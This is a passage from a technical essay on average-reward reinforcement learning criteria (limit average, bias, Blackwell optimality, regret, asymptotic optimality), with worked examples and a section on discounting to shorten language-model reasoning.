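If the rewards keep cycling, the sum doesn't settle. An agent that services its machine only after a breakdown earns 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … from a fresh machine, with a limit average of 2/3. The running sum of the differences between its rewards and that average cycles through 1/3, 2/3, 0. The definition therefore uses the long-run average of these running sums, which is 1/3. It is 0 for a worn machine and −1/3 for a broken one, so starting with a fresh machine is worth 1/3 of a unit of reward more than starting with a worn one.

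A policy is bias optimal if it has the best limit average from every state and, among the policies that do, the highest bias from every state. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has such a policy.

The limit average and the bias together meet two demands that no single real number can meet, as Basu and Mitra proved. Swapping the rewards of two steps changes neither number, and raising one reward raises the bias. The pair escapes the theorem because it is not a single number: the bias counts only when the averages are equal. (This works only for records that have both numbers.)

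For the same reason, the bias answers the dominance argument but not Chichilnisky's complaint about a dictatorship of the future.

### How the bias appears in a discounted sum

The bias also links the limit average to geometric discounting. Let V(γ) be the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, without the multiplier 1 − γ, and let g be the limit average. Writing each reward as g plus its difference from g gives

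V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + [(r₁ − g) + γ(r₂ − g) + γ²(r₃ − g) + …]

As γ approaches 1, the weights in the bracket approach 1 and the bracket approaches the bias. This remains true for cycling rewards, if we average the running sums as above. So

V(γ) = g/(1 − γ) + bias + a term that tends to 0

Dewanto and Gallagher trace this expansion to a 1962 article by David Blackwell. The table shows a check of the expansion for a discount factor of 0.99.

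| Record | g/(1 − γ) | Bias | Sum of the two | Exact discounted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 100 | −1 | 99 | 99 |
| Long route | 100 | −3 | 97 | 97.03 |
| Fresh machine | 66.667 | 0.333 | 67 | 67.001 |

For the long route with γ = 0.99, the bracket is −(1 + γ + γ²) = −2.9701, so the leftover term is about 0.03. With γ = 0.999, the leftover term is only about 0.003.

If we multiply every term by 1 − γ, the bias term goes to zero as γ approaches 1 and only g remains. This also shows that early rewards don't affect the long-run average.

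### Earning more and earning sooner

Suppose a third route pays an advance of 1 at once, followed by one unpaid step and then the job. Its rewards are 1, 0, 1, 1, …, compared with 0, 1, 1, 1, … for the short route, so the two differ only in the order of the first two rewards. Both routes lose one unit in total, so both have a bias of −1. A higher total would raise the bias, but in this case earning sooner does not. With a discount factor of 0.99, the advance route scores 99.01 and the short route 99. The difference is exactly 1 − γ, so it disappears as γ approaches 1.

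To break such ties, Arthur Veinott introduced a family of criteria in 1969, numbered n = −1, 0, 1 and so on. A policy is n-discount optimal if, from every starting state, its lead in discounted value over each other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, has a limit of at least 0 as γ approaches 1. A higher n magnifies smaller leads.

| n | Short route's lead over the long one, after dividing | Advance route's lead over the short one, after dividing |
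|---|---|---|
| −1 | tends to 0 | tends to 0 |
| 0 | tends to 2 | tends to 0 |
| 1 | grows without bound | 1 |

The criterion with n = −1 is equivalent to having the best limit average, and the one with n = 0 is bias optimality. A policy that meets any criterion in the family also meets all those with smaller n.

Blackwell optimality is the strictest of these criteria. It requires a policy to be optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Veinott showed that in a process with N states, N-discount optimality is equivalent to Blackwell optimality.

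Each criterion has its own number, such as the limit average or the bias. The number for n = 1 is calculated by replacing each reward with minus the bias of the agent's current state and adding up the results. The short route has a bias of −1 at the fork and 0 at the job, which gives 1. The advance route has a bias of −1 at the fork and still −1 after the advance, because the unpaid step is yet to come, which gives 2. The advance route scores higher because the agent has already collected the reward that it would still have ahead of it on the short route. The long route would get 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, but its lower bias already rules it out.

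How far up the family to go depends on whether earlier rewards should count for more. Someone who counts all steps equally has a reason to stop at the bias, because at n = 1 swapping the first two rewards changes the ranking. Someone who prefers earlier rewards has a reason to go to n = 1. It is harder to see who needs n = 2. Compare the openings 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, 1, 0, followed by identical rewards. They have the same total, and on average the reward arrives at the same time. The first has a discounted lead of (1 − γ)²/2, so it ranks higher at n = 2, but it would be odd to call the second agent lazy for earning everything in the middle step.

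### Comparing running totals

Overtaking criteria, such as the catching-up criterion, compare policies by one's lead over the other in total reward after m steps. Under the strict version, a policy fails if it stays behind any rival by at least some fixed amount, or keeps falling behind by that much. Sometimes no policy passes. If one agent repeats the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 and another repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, the first agent's lead cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0 forever. Each agent repeatedly falls behind by 1, so neither overtakes the other.

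The average-overtaking criterion averages one agent's lead over the other across all stopping dates. Here that average is 0, so the agents tie. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) lists this criterion as equivalent to bias optimality and to 0-discount optimality. Under 1-discount optimality, the first agent wins because it leads before it trails in each cycle.

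The mean lead also shows that the bias depends partly on timing. An agent that earns 1, 0, 1, 0, … is ahead of one that earns 0, 1, 0, 1, … by 1 at every odd step and level with it at every even step. Its mean lead is 1/2, and the biases are 1/4 and −1/4. The biases differ because the first agent gets every reward one step earlier. Moving a single reward earlier would not change the bias.

### Policy iteration, one layer at a time

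Policy iteration is a standard method for finding a best policy when the rewards and transitions are known. It evaluates a policy, changes some actions for the better, and evaluates again. For the higher criteria it works in layers:

1. For the current policy, compute the limit average, the bias and the next number from each state.
2. In each state, look for an action that leads to a higher limit average. Actions that tie go on to the next comparison.
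3. Among these, look for an action with a higher sum of its reward and the bias of the next state.
4. Among the actions that still tie, compare the next state's number for n = 1, and continue upwards as far as required. After any improvement, evaluate the new policy and start again.

Suppose the agent at the fork starts with the long route. All three routes lead to a limit average of 1, so the first comparison changes nothing. In the second, the long route gets 0 − 2 = −2, the short route 0 + 0 = 0, and the advance route 1 − 1 = 0. The agent switches to either the short or the advance route, say the short one. The third comparison gives 0 for the short route, which leads straight to the job, and 1 for the advance route. The agent switches to the advance route and is finished.

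The layers can interact, though, and a policy may look finished when its bias is still too low. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two states, which one can picture as towns called West and East. A day in West gives a reward of 2, and a day in East gives 2 + θ, where θ is a number close to 0. Moving from East to West gives 3, and moving from West to East gives 0. Some of these rewards are above 1, but rescaling them would change nothing. For now, θ is exactly 0.

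| Policy | Limit average | Bias from West | Bias from East |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in East | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Stay in either town | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle in West | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Settling in West is the only bias-optimal policy. But suppose the agent's current policy is to settle in East. In West, moving gets 0 + 0 = 0 and staying gets 2 − 2 = 0, so they tie. In East, staying gets 2 and moving gets 3 − 2 = 1. The agent finds nothing to improve because its bias values are calculated for a policy that will move it to East at the next step even if it stays in West now. Only the comparison for n = 1 breaks the tie in West, in favor of staying. After another evaluation, moving from East to West is worth 3 and staying is worth 2, so the agent ends up with the policy of settling in West.

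An agent can go wrong even if it knows the best possible bias values, 0 in West and 1 in East. In East, staying gets 2 + 1 and moving gets 3 + 0, so the two choices tie. The agent may therefore put off the move forever and never collect the extra unit. Hutter's agent also keeps waiting, but it does so for a larger reward, whereas here waiting another day makes no difference to the total. The fix is again to add a criterion, this time scoring each day by minus the best bias. A day in East then scores −1 and a day in West scores 0, so the agent has to leave East to get the best average.

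### Learning which policy is best

An agent that has to learn the rewards from experience has a harder task. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Mahadevan (1996) compared the learning methods of the time and found that several could provably reach the best limit average, but none could reliably pick out the bias-optimal policies among those that achieve it. Methods that can do so now exist, though their guarantees are limited.

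Suppose that θ is unknown in the two-town example and each reward includes random noise. East has the higher limit average if θ is above 0, and West is best otherwise. An agent that trusts its estimates will fail when θ is exactly 0. However much data it has, its estimate of θ will be above 0 about half the time, so it will keep recommending East about that often.

The algorithm that Boone and Tuynman propose tries all actions at random and runs layered policy iteration on the estimated rewards and transitions. At each layer, it treats actions as tied if they are within a tolerance of the best. After t steps the tolerance is t^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the noise in the estimates. After 10,000 steps the tolerance is 0.1, while the typical error in the estimate of θ is about 0.02. After 100 million steps the tolerance is 0.01 and the error is about 0.0002. The algorithm therefore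 ends up recognizing true ties without mistaking real differences for ties. Boone and Tuynman prove that the probability of recommending a wrong policy tends to zero for any criterion in the family.

This can take a very long time. If θ is 0.001, the tolerance doesn't fall below it until step one trillion, and until then the agent may still recommend West because of its better start. Someone who followed that advice would lose 0.001 units per step in exchange for a one-time gain of at most 2 units. The proof guarantees that the agent eventually gives the right answer, but it puts no useful limit on how much reward can be lost before then when two policies are nearly tied.

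The agent also cannot always tell when it has found the right policy. Boone and Tuynman assume that the agent can get from every state to every other. They show that it can then stop after a finite time and certify its answer, with a chance of error below any level chosen in advance, exactly when the process has a unique Bellman optimal policy. This roughly means a policy that passes the comparisons for limit average and bias when those comparisons use the policy's own bias values. With θ = 0, settling in East and settling in West both pass, so the agent cannot certify an answer, even though only West is bias optimal.

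Uniqueness is necessary because a learner that stops after finitely many steps would probably have seen much the same data in a process with very slightly different rewards and transitions. Its answer must be right for that process too. But if there are two Bellman optimal policies, a tiny change can make either of them the only one with the best limit average, as a slightly positive θ does for East and a slightly negative θ does for West, so no single answer is right in both cases. When the Bellman optimal policy is unique, it stays optimal under all small enough changes, and the learner can stop once its uncertainty is within that range.

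The condition is the same for every criterion, even the plain limit average. With θ = 0, the two towns tie on limit average, so recommending either would be correct. The learner still can't safely stop, because it can never rule out that one town is slightly worse.

The obstacle disappears if the designer accepts a nearly optimal policy. A learner that may fall short of the best average by 0.01 per step can choose either town once it knows that θ is less than 0.01. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, determine how much data this takes, up to a constant factor, when the learner can sample every action in every state and fixes the number of samples in advance. That number grows in proportion to 1 plus the gap between the highest and lowest optimal bias, and with the inverse square of the permitted shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes four times the data. The bias thus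 measures how hard it is to learn a good limit average, because it shows how much the starting state can matter. But a policy within 0.01 of the best average may still perform very badly at the start.

Yu and Heidt deal with environments in which some decisions are irreversible, so the best limit average differs between starting states. Their basic method needs a map of which states can follow which, and it eventually finds a policy with the best limit average, but it can ignore everything else. In one of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn 0 forever, or move to another state, receiving a single reward of 1 or −1 for the move and 0 from then on. The limit average is 0 in every case, so nothing in the basic method favors collecting the 1 or avoiding the −1.

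A more elaborate version works in two stages. It first subtracts the best limit average from the rewards and estimates the best bias by discounted learning. It then uses the negative of that bias as a new reward and maximises the long-run average of that reward, which prevents the endless delay in the two towns. With fine enough settings, the resulting policies are eventually bias optimal or close to it.

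Yu and Heidt tested their methods on 100 randomly generated environments. The basic method reached the best limit average from about 96 per cent of states, and the two-stage method from slightly fewer. But the basic method earned much less reward before the agent settled into its long-run pattern, while the two-stage method earned nearly as much as an exactly bias-optimal policy. They measured this early reward rather than the bias itself, but the complaint about laziness is about early reward.

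Dewanto and Gallagher point out that setting the discount factor extremely close to 1 to avoid these problems can fail on a real computer. With a factor of 0.999999999, the short route scores 999,999,999 and the advance route scores one billionth more. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so the two scores come out equal. The factor has to be high enough to rank policies by limit average first, but low enough that rounding doesn't erase the remaining differences. Yu and Heidt avoid the huge scores by subtracting the limit average first, as in reward centering.

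### Shorter reasoning in language models

The same kind of tie can occur when a language model reasons before it answers. The model writes its reasoning in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a program then checks the final answer. If every correct answer receives a reward of 1, a long chain of reasoning that reaches the correct answer scores the same as a short one. The task ends, so the score is not an average over an infinite run, but delay doesn't lower it either.

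Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, break the tie with a discount factor slightly below 1. Let p be the probability of a correct answer and L the average number of steps in the successful attempts. They show that the expected discounted reward is

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)] + a remainder of order (1 − γ)²

As γ approaches 1, the discounted reward ranks policies first by accuracy, just as it ranks them first by limit average in an endless run. The length of successful attempts matters only when policies are equally accurate. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

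The factor must be close enough to 1, however, or it will favour a faster but less accurate policy. Suppose one policy is always right at step 3 and another is right 90 per cent of the time at step 2. They score γ² and 0.9γ, so the more accurate one scores higher only if γ is above 0.9. Similarly, with a factor of 0.9999, saving 50 tokens raises the value of a correct answer by about 0.5 per cent, so a policy that saves them can score higher even if it loses nearly that proportion of its correct answers.

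Ayoub and colleagues trained four open models on mathematics problems with and without discounting. They discounted only the reward for correctness and counted only reasoning tokens towards the discount. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on school problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model, because a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. Where it mattered, they gave the discounted models extra attempts so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens.

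| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting (%) | Accuracy with discounting (%) | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
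| Phi-4, Minerva | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |

The fourth model, Qwen2.5 14B, used 14 to 22 per cent fewer tokens on the same four tests as Phi-4. Its accuracy rose by 9.5 points on AMC 2023 and changed by less than 1 point on the others.

The accuracies are nearly equal partly because Ayoub and colleagues chose the discount factor that gave the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. But the figures in the table come from separate evaluations, and they show that much of the reasoning was unnecessary for these models, which are far weaker than current ones. The large gains on the two competition tests are less certain. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a 5-point gain amounts to fewer than two problems.

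In a further test with a smaller model, stronger discounting kept shortening the responses but eventually reduced accuracy. The theory predicts this, because below some threshold the discount factor no longer just breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues recommend searching for the lowest factor that doesn't reduce accuracy in training. This requires a model trained without discounting for comparison, and tasks short enough to finish many times.

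### When the bias does not exist

Hutter considered this kind of remedy in 2003, calling it relative or differential gain. He granted that it works in Markov decision processes with a single recurrent class, meaning one set of states that the agent keeps revisiting whichever state it starts from. But in the more general environments he had in mind, the sum of the differences from the average may be infinite or may never settle on a value.

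Hutter finds infinite values acceptable because they can still be ordered, but they bring back some of the old ties. For example, an agent that earns 0.8 at every step except the perfect squares, where it idles, has a relative gain of minus infinity. A second agent that also idles at the perfect cubes has the same relative gain, even though the first agent never does worse and does better infinitely often.

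His main objection is that the relative gain may not exist. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 at every step except steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where it alternates between 1 and 0, starting with 1. Its limit average is 0.5. Its lead over an agent that always earns 0.5 switches between 0.5 and 0 at those same steps, and each stretch is twice as long as the one before. The mean of the lead over all stopping dates also never settles, but keeps swinging between 1/6 and 1/3.

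If the steady agent gets a bonus of 0.25 at the first step, its bias is 0.25, which lies between those two levels. The mean lead then keeps changing sign, so neither agent ranks above the other. An agent in a finite Markov decision process that chooses actions from the current state alone cannot produce such a record, but nothing rules it out in Hutter's broader class of environments. The lead is half of the doubling record that has no limit average, and Hutter calls the difficulty "just the old convergence problem in slightly different form".

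## A learner that must make mistakes first

Nothing justifies the idle start of Agent B, which earns nothing for a million steps and then 0.8 per step. But an agent that doesn't know its environment has to try things out, and some of them will go badly. If a good score required good performance from the first step, no learner could get one. This is the best defence of ignoring a poor start, and Majeed accepts it in the same chapter where he objects to laziness. He grants that a learner may have to act badly at first to gain information, so it is "not unreasonable" to ask only that it does well eventually.

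### The cost of finding out

The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.4, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it pulls the left arm first with probability p, its expected loss on that pull is 0.2 × (1 − p) when the left arm is better and 0.2 × p when the right arm is better. The two losses add to 0.2, so under any policy at least one is 0.1 or more.

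One pull gives little evidence about which arm is better. The agent could pull each arm 100 times and then stay with the one that gave more reward. It gives up 20 in expected reward during this trial, and there is still about a 0.2 per cent chance that it picks the worse arm and loses 0.2 per step forever. The expected loss from that mistake is about 0.0004 per step, or roughly 400 over a million steps. An agent that pulls a random arm at every tenth step never gets stuck on the worse arm, but it keeps losing 0.01 per step. To reach the best limit average, an agent has to keep testing the arm that looks worse, but more and more rarely.

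The need to learn from mistakes justifies ignoring early losses only when the agent learns while its reward is being counted. Zurek and Chen study a learner that practises on a simulator, where a bad action uses up a sample but loses no reward.

### Regret

Regret is the reward an agent has lost after T steps compared with always earning the best possible limit average, g:

regret(T) = T × g − expected total reward after T steps

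In the bandit, g is 0.6 and each pull of the worse arm adds 0.2 to the regret. Dividing by T gives

regret(T)/T = g − expected running average at step T

The right-hand side tends to zero exactly when the running average tends to g. A learner therefore achieves the best limit average exactly when its regret grows more slowly than T. All such learners have the same limit average, however much their regrets differ.

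| Regret | Value at T = 1,000,000 | Shortfall in the running average | Steps until the shortfall is down to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln T | 14 | 0.000014 | about 650 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 |
| T/ln T | 72,000 | 0.072 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ |

The third learner reaches the best limit average in theory, but nobody will ever see it come within 0.01.

An agent that has nothing to learn can have regret too. If 0.8 is the best limit average available, B's regret is 800,000 from step one million onwards. Agent C, which idles at the perfect squares, has a regret of about 0.8 × √T. (For a fixed policy with the best limit average in a finite Markov decision process, the long-run mean of the regret is the bias with its sign reversed.)

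### How little can a learner lose?

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that on a given bandit, the regret of any consistent learner must grow at least like a constant times ln T, and that some learners achieve this. A learner is consistent if its regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every bandit in the class. The condition is necessary because an agent that always pulls the left arm has no regret when the left arm is better.

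The constant depends on how hard it is to tell the arms apart. In the example, each pull of the worse arm provides on average 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.081 units of evidence against the possibility that its mean reward is slightly above 0.6. The agent needs about ln T units to reduce the chance of being misled to around 1/T. It therefore has to pull the worse arm about (ln T)/0.081 times, losing an average of 0.2 in reward each time. Over a million steps, that is about 170 pulls and a regret of 34.

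Other lower bounds are much higher. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) cites a worst-case regret for bandits that grows like the square root of T × K, where K is the number of arms. For Markov decision processes, it grows like the square root of T × S × A × D, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the diameter. The diameter is the expected time the quickest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest.

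These bounds are consistent with the logarithmic one because they fix T first and then choose the hardest environment for that T. Suppose the arms pay with probabilities 0.5005 and 0.4995. After 500,000 pulls of each, the better arm is ahead by 500 payouts on average, but chance alone typically produces a difference that large. A learner may therefore still be guessing after a million steps, with a regret of about 500. The logarithmic formula gives 6,900 for the same case, although pulling the worse arm every time would give a regret of only 1,000. The formula becomes accurate only in much longer runs.

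For Markov decision processes, researchers long had a matching logarithmic result only for ergodic processes, which here means that the agent keeps returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extend the lower bound to communicating processes, in which the agent only needs to be able to reach any state from any other. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm that attains this bound. The algorithm's expected regret is K × ln T plus a remainder that grows more slowly than ln T, and no consistent learner can have a smaller constant K. The result requires finitely many states and actions and a mild condition on the class of processes the agent considers possible.

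Unlike a bandit learner with a single best arm, the algorithm has to gather information while it acts optimally, which Boone calls "co-exploration". In the two-town example, a day in either West or East earns 2 and a round trip subtracts 1. A learner that settled in West could never rule out that East is better by some tiny amount. The smaller the amount, the more days in East it takes to detect it, so the number of days in each town has to grow faster than ln T. But the number of round trips has to grow more slowly than ln T, or the travel would raise the regret above the minimum. The learner therefore has to stay longer and longer in each town before switching.

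Boone and Maillard also prove that computing K is very hard in general.

### Doing well eventually, in any environment

In environments where the whole history can matter, the best limit average may not exist. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) instead measures, at each step, the gap between the highest discounted value any policy could get from that point on and the discounted value the agent will get. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if this gap tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps so far tends to zero, so it may keep making serious mistakes at a vanishing share of steps.

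Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount weights, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could simulate. Suppose the agent can press "up" for a reward of 0.5 or "down" for 0, and its discount factor is 0.99. A run of 29 "downs" loses it about a quarter of its value, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must stop making such runs after some step. A second environment is identical up to that step, but from then on the 29th "down" in a row, and every "down" after it, gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this because it no longer makes such runs, so it keeps getting 0.5 when it could get a value of about 0.75.

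Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, show that this argument need not apply to an agent that acts randomly, provided that its horizon doesn't keep growing. The probability of exploring can tend to zero while the agent still explores infinitely often. In the example, an agent could press "down" at step t with probability t^(−1/29), deciding independently at each step. The chance of 29 presses in a row is then about 1/t, and these chances add up to infinity, so such runs keep occurring. But the probability of pressing "down" falls very slowly. It is still 0.62 at step one million and doesn't reach 0.01 until step 10⁵⁸. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more.

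Weak asymptotic optimality is easier to achieve. Lattimore and Hutter's agent achieves it with geometric discounting. The agent goes through a list of environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At each step k, it also has a 1/k chance of starting a burst of about ln k random actions. No computer could run this agent exactly, and no deterministic computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because for any such policy there is an environment that simulates it and gives a reward of 1 only for actions the policy doesn't choose.

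A deterministic policy cannot be even weakly optimal with Hutter's weights 1/(k(k + 1)), under which the horizon equals the agent's age. To be sure of missing nothing, an agent of age t would have to explore for another t steps, and do so again and again, which would take up too much of the run.

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) describes an agent that eventually acts optimally at every step if the list of possible environments is finite and all of them are deterministic.

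Hutter conjectured that his learning agent AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that AIXI stops when it expects to lose more than it gains by exploring further.

Settling for a known, slightly worse option can be better than searching for the best one. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one arm of a bandit is known to pay slightly less than 1. Say it pays 0.999, and one of 1,000 other arms pays 1 while the rest pay nothing. An agent that settles for the known arm has a regret of 1 after 1,000 steps. An agent that searches for the best arm loses about 500 on average and needs about 500,000 steps to make up for it. The searcher still has the higher limit average. The defence of a poor start is therefore limited, because a criterion that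 ignores all finite losses also ignores the losses from any finite amount of exploration.

### Majeed's three standards

Majeed groups policies into three nested sets, each allowing a small margin of error. The strictest contains policies that are nearly optimal after every history, which a learner usually can't achieve. The next contains policies that fall short of optimal by more than the margin only finitely many times. The widest contains policies whose average shortfall ends up within the margin, even if they go on making mistakes forever.

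B belongs to the second set because its gap is zero after the idle start. The criterion that Majeed finds reasonable for learners therefore ignores the same million steps as the limit average does. It depends only on an agent's eventual performance, so an agent that starts by learning and one that starts by idling can both meet it.

### The agent in the pit

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors at the first step. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 0.8 per step forever, and the other leads to a pit that gives no reward and has no exit. An agent that enters the pit is asymptotically optimal from then on, even in the strong sense. No agent could get any reward from inside the pit, so the gap between its reward and the best achievable reward is zero.

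The limit average from the start does penalise the jump, since it is 0 for this agent and 0.8 for an agent that takes the other door. This agent's regret grows by 0.8 at every step. The table compares four agents by these measures.

| Agent | Limit average | Regret | Does the gap tend to zero? | Does the average gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idles for a million steps, then acts optimally | best | stops growing | yes | yes |
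| Pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | best | grows like ln T | no | yes |
| Pulls a random arm at every tenth step | below the best | grows like T | no | no |
| Jumps into the pit | 0 | grows like T | yes | yes |

Lattimore and Hutter point out this flaw themselves, using an inescapable "hell" state as their example. They consider it unavoidable for learners in environments where mistakes can be irreversible. Majeed calls it a serious weakness and gives it as one reason researchers usually assume that the agent can recover from mistakes.

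The problem also arises before an agent falls into a trap. Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because there might be treasure inside. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a related theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that no course of action brings nearly the highest possible reward forever, and show that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, every conceivable event either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they count as incapacitated. They propose instead an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, but it is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

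The limit average is stricter about traps, but it can be too strict. If the doors are unmarked, no learner can be sure of avoiding the pit, so every policy has an expected regret of at least 0.4 × T for one of the two arrangements of the doors. An agent that jumps into a marked pit gets the same limit average as one that picked the wrong unmarked door.

When the environment is recoverable, the two approaches largely agree. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible up to step t and then switches to the best policy can expect almost the same value from step t as one that followed the best policy all along, with the difference tending to zero as t grows. They prove that in such an environment, any agent whose expected gap tends to zero has regret that grows more slowly than T, provided the discount weights are positive and decreasing and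 their horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The converse is false. The agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has regret that grows more slowly than T, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and arms that always give rewards of 0 and 1, its gap is at least 0.01 at each of those steps.

### Does regret answer the charge of unfairness?

Regret measured at a given step distinguishes agent B from agent A, which earns 0.8 from the start and has no regret. Someone who objects that the limit average ranks the two agents equally can compare their regret at that step instead.

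But researchers usually compare how fast regret grows. B's regret stops growing, so by this standard B ties with A again and ranks ahead of every consistent learner on the noisy bandit, even though a learner with a regret of ln T would need e^800,000 steps to lose as much as B. Boone's stricter standard, which also compares the constant K, doesn't penalize a long idle start either. An agent could idle for a million steps in a communicating process and then run Boone's algorithm, and its regret would still count as asymptotically optimal, because any fixed loss eventually becomes small compared with ln T.

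Regret also doesn't show why an agent lost reward. Suppose an agent knows that one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but not which is which. One pull is enough to find out. If the agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it does so 20 times in the first million steps, for a regret of 20. That is less than the 34 that the asymptotic formula gives for the best learners on the noisy bandit, even though only the first of the 20 mistakes can be explained by the agent not knowing which arm was better.

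A fairer test would count only an agent's regret above the lowest possible for a learner that started with the same knowledge. For bandits and communicating processes, the lower bounds give a rough idea of that minimum, at least in long runs. General environments have no comparable benchmark, and Leike and colleagues think guarantees for a finite run are probably impossible there without further assumptions.
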